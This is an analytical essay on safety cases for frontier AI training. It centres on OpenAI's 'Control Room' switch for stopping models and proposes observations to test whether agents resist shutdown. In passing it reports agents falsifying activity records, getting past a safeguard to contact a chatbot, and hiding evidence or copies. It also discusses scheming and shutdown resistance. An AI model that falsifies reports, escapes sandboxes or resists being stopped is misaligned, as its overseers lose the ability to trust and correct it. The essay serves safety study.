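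OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reward-based training of their most advanced models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

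Several of the guidelines concern stopping a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, much like the watchdog timer on a robot arm. Each of several senior managers could veto a run, and their performance reviews would take safety into account. The Indian Express adds that developers should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, which matters because some agents falsified theirs in July. The guidelines cover only training, so a company would need a separate safety argument for models its staff or customers use.

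OpenAI has since built a switch that such a case could describe. OpenAI's *Control Room* sets out a central system for stopping models on its research computers, and Raj (2026) explains how the system works in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets an identity number from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
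3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor or a member of staff has ordered a stop, the engine refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse everything. The design doesn't need the agent's cooperation or any shutdown code in the job, so it is a good example of what ordinary engineering can do and a large improvement on the stop that failed in September.

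A safety case for this switch would have to support at least five claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What OpenAI has reported |
|---|---|---|
| The switch reaches every copy | Surprise searches for copies outside the system | Constant checks for such copies; in July it had missed one version |
| It works in time | Timed drills, from the first sign of trouble to the last output | A maximum of 35 seconds after the order |
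| The agent can't disable it | Attacks on the switch by the most capable models available | Such attacks on its sandboxes |
| Stopping does no serious harm | Hazard analysis, and practice with the fallback | Jobs may keep running without model output |
| The agent doesn't stop people from wanting to use it | Evidence that it reports honestly when a report could lead to a stop | Tests of alignment and of how well monitors can detect bad behaviour |

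The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes the checks for stray copies. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the switch. OpenAI also hasn't said how often staff have used it or how many stops were false alarms. An outsider therefore can't yet tell whether the second claim would still be true in difficult conditions.

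The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program has decided to stop the job. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of a problem, and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 actions in that hour and seven more while the stop takes effect. A better switch could therefore save the most time by speeding up detection and the decision to stop.

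Ordinary engineering supports the fifth claim least well, because an agent could leave Control Room alone and hide the evidence that would make someone use it. In *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, researchers from Apollo Research, AISI and other organisations sketch how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). They say the sketch still lacks details that a strong safety case would need.

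#### What critics say about safety cases

A company that writes a safety case for its own system has an interest in concluding that the system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. An independent reviewer whose job was to find flaws in the argument might have caught the false assumption in OpenAI's safety case for its September run, although OpenAI had been looking for such gaps too.

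Rueß and Burton point out that people often can't specify everything they want a system to do in an open environment. A safety case may then correctly show that the system meets its specification even though the specification leaves out something important, and better record-keeping would not fix this.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement if the company carried it out, but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to break a rule as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it. By that standard, the agent's first failed attempt to contact the chatbot in September would have counted, before it found a way through. Engineers in aviation and other industries similarly study near misses. Counting attempts would also give an early measure of whether training had made agents less inclined to look for gaps in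 safeguards, which a count of successful escapes can't do.

### Observations that would separate the views

People on all sides can explain most past incidents in their own terms, so it would help if they said in advance what they expect. The table gives predictions that follow from the main arguments for each view.

| Observation | If ordinary engineering is enough | If specialised research is needed | If the main problem is the wider system |
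|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to clear, signed stop requests as models improve | Stays near zero | Rises on long tasks, or when agents can influence whether people send a request | Depends more on the set-up than on the model |
| Unannounced full-stop drills | Soon succeed after a few repairs | Succeed until agents learn how to get round them | Fail over missing copies, unclear authority and poor fallbacks |
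| New sandbox escapes for the same amount of searching | Fall as engineers close gaps | Rise with each more capable model | Fall when engineers simplify the system |
| Behaviour in tests that models do and don't recognise | About the same | Worse in tests they don't recognise | May differ, so permissions must limit the harm either way |

The first row needs an experiment in which researchers give successive generations of models the same tasks, instructions and signed requests. Some tasks would have to last for days, and the agent would need both honest and dishonest ways to affect whether anyone asked it to stop, such as choosing what to put in a progress report. If resistance stayed near zero over several generations, the case for specialised research would be much weaker. If resistance rose despite clear instructions, developers could no longer attribute it to misunderstanding.

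Thorstad would want more than tests with harmless maths problems before he accepted that AI systems are likely to resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Researchers could simulate a job in which carrying on does serious damage, and have the operators explain this when they ask the agent to stop. If an agent that ignored a shutdown during the maths problems stopped here, that would support his view. But a dramatic scenario is easier to recognise as a test. A realistic job with a modest harm, such as corrupting customer records, would be better evidence about how agents behave, though weaker evidence about a catastrophe.

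A full-stop drill tests the company more than the model. An inspector would arrive without notice and ask staff to stop every research copy of one family of models. She would time how long the copies kept producing output, then search for any still running. She could also have someone start an unregistered copy beforehand to check whether the company's own search finds it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the failed stop in September, which was in effect an unplanned drill.

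Drills are too expensive for a company to run thousands of them, and after ten clean drills the failure rate could still be about one in four. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults, and the kind of fault they find helps show whether more research is needed. If the inspector keeps finding forgotten copies and staff who don't know whether they may stop a run, the company needs better management. If agents have been hiding copies or altering the list of jobs, the company needs to find out why.

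OpenAI already collects much of the evidence for the third row. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should have no contact with. If OpenAI published how many new gaps in its defences each model found in a fixed amount of computing time, outsiders could see whether the engineers or the models were gaining. The computing time would need to be fixed because a company that searches harder will find more gaps even if its defences are improving.

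### The cost of being wrong

The evidence will take years to collect, and developers have to decide what research to fund before then. They could fund work that turns out to be unnecessary, or later need research that nobody has done.

What OpenAI spent on caution in 2026 is not evidence that specialised research is too expensive. Its new monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing it covers, and stricter security caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Most of this money and time went on monitors, sandboxes and repairs, which are ordinary safety engineering that a developer would mostly need anyway.

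Specialised research takes skilled people away from fixing sandboxes, and its methods may carry the safety tax that Thorstad describes. But a company that studies a method without adopting it bears little of that tax, so developers can fund experiments on neutral agents now and decide whether to build products that way later, when they know more about shutdown resistance.

A rough calculation shows how much the decision depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose a research programme costs *C*, ordinary methods have a chance *q* of leaving a gap that leads to a loss *L*, and the research would prevent a share *r* of such losses. It is worth funding when

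*qrL* > *C*.

If the programme costs $1 billion and would prevent one loss in five, it pays for itself when *q* is above 2.5 percent for a loss of $200 billion, or above 25 percent for a loss of $20 billion. Two people whose estimates of *q* differ by a factor of several could therefore still agree to fund the programme, if they think a very large loss is possible.

The formula is easy to abuse, because if *L* stands for human extinction, it will justify almost any spending on almost any project, however small *q* and *r* are. Thorstad's demand for better evidence is useful because it directs attention to whether the danger is likely and whether a proposed measure would reduce it. The Roots of Progress also warns that excessive concern for safety has held back nuclear power and delayed medical treatments that would have saved lives. Delaying useful AI could do similar harm.

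The need for more research also depends on whether people can pay for the damage afterwards. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage from training if it stayed well within what the developer could pay and the developer did pay. He thinks the case is very different if the damage has no limit. This fits the earlier distinction between accidents people can learn from and failures that allow no second attempt. A developer can start with ordinary safeguards and add research when accidents show a need, but research on failures that allow no second attempt has to come first, and it may take longer than the interval between one model and the next.

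A single company has too little reason to pay for that research, since it bears the cost while its rivals share the benefit. Anews reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A standard that required every developer to publish drill results, attempted escapes and resistance rates would spread the burden of caution and provide much of the evidence now missing from the dispute.
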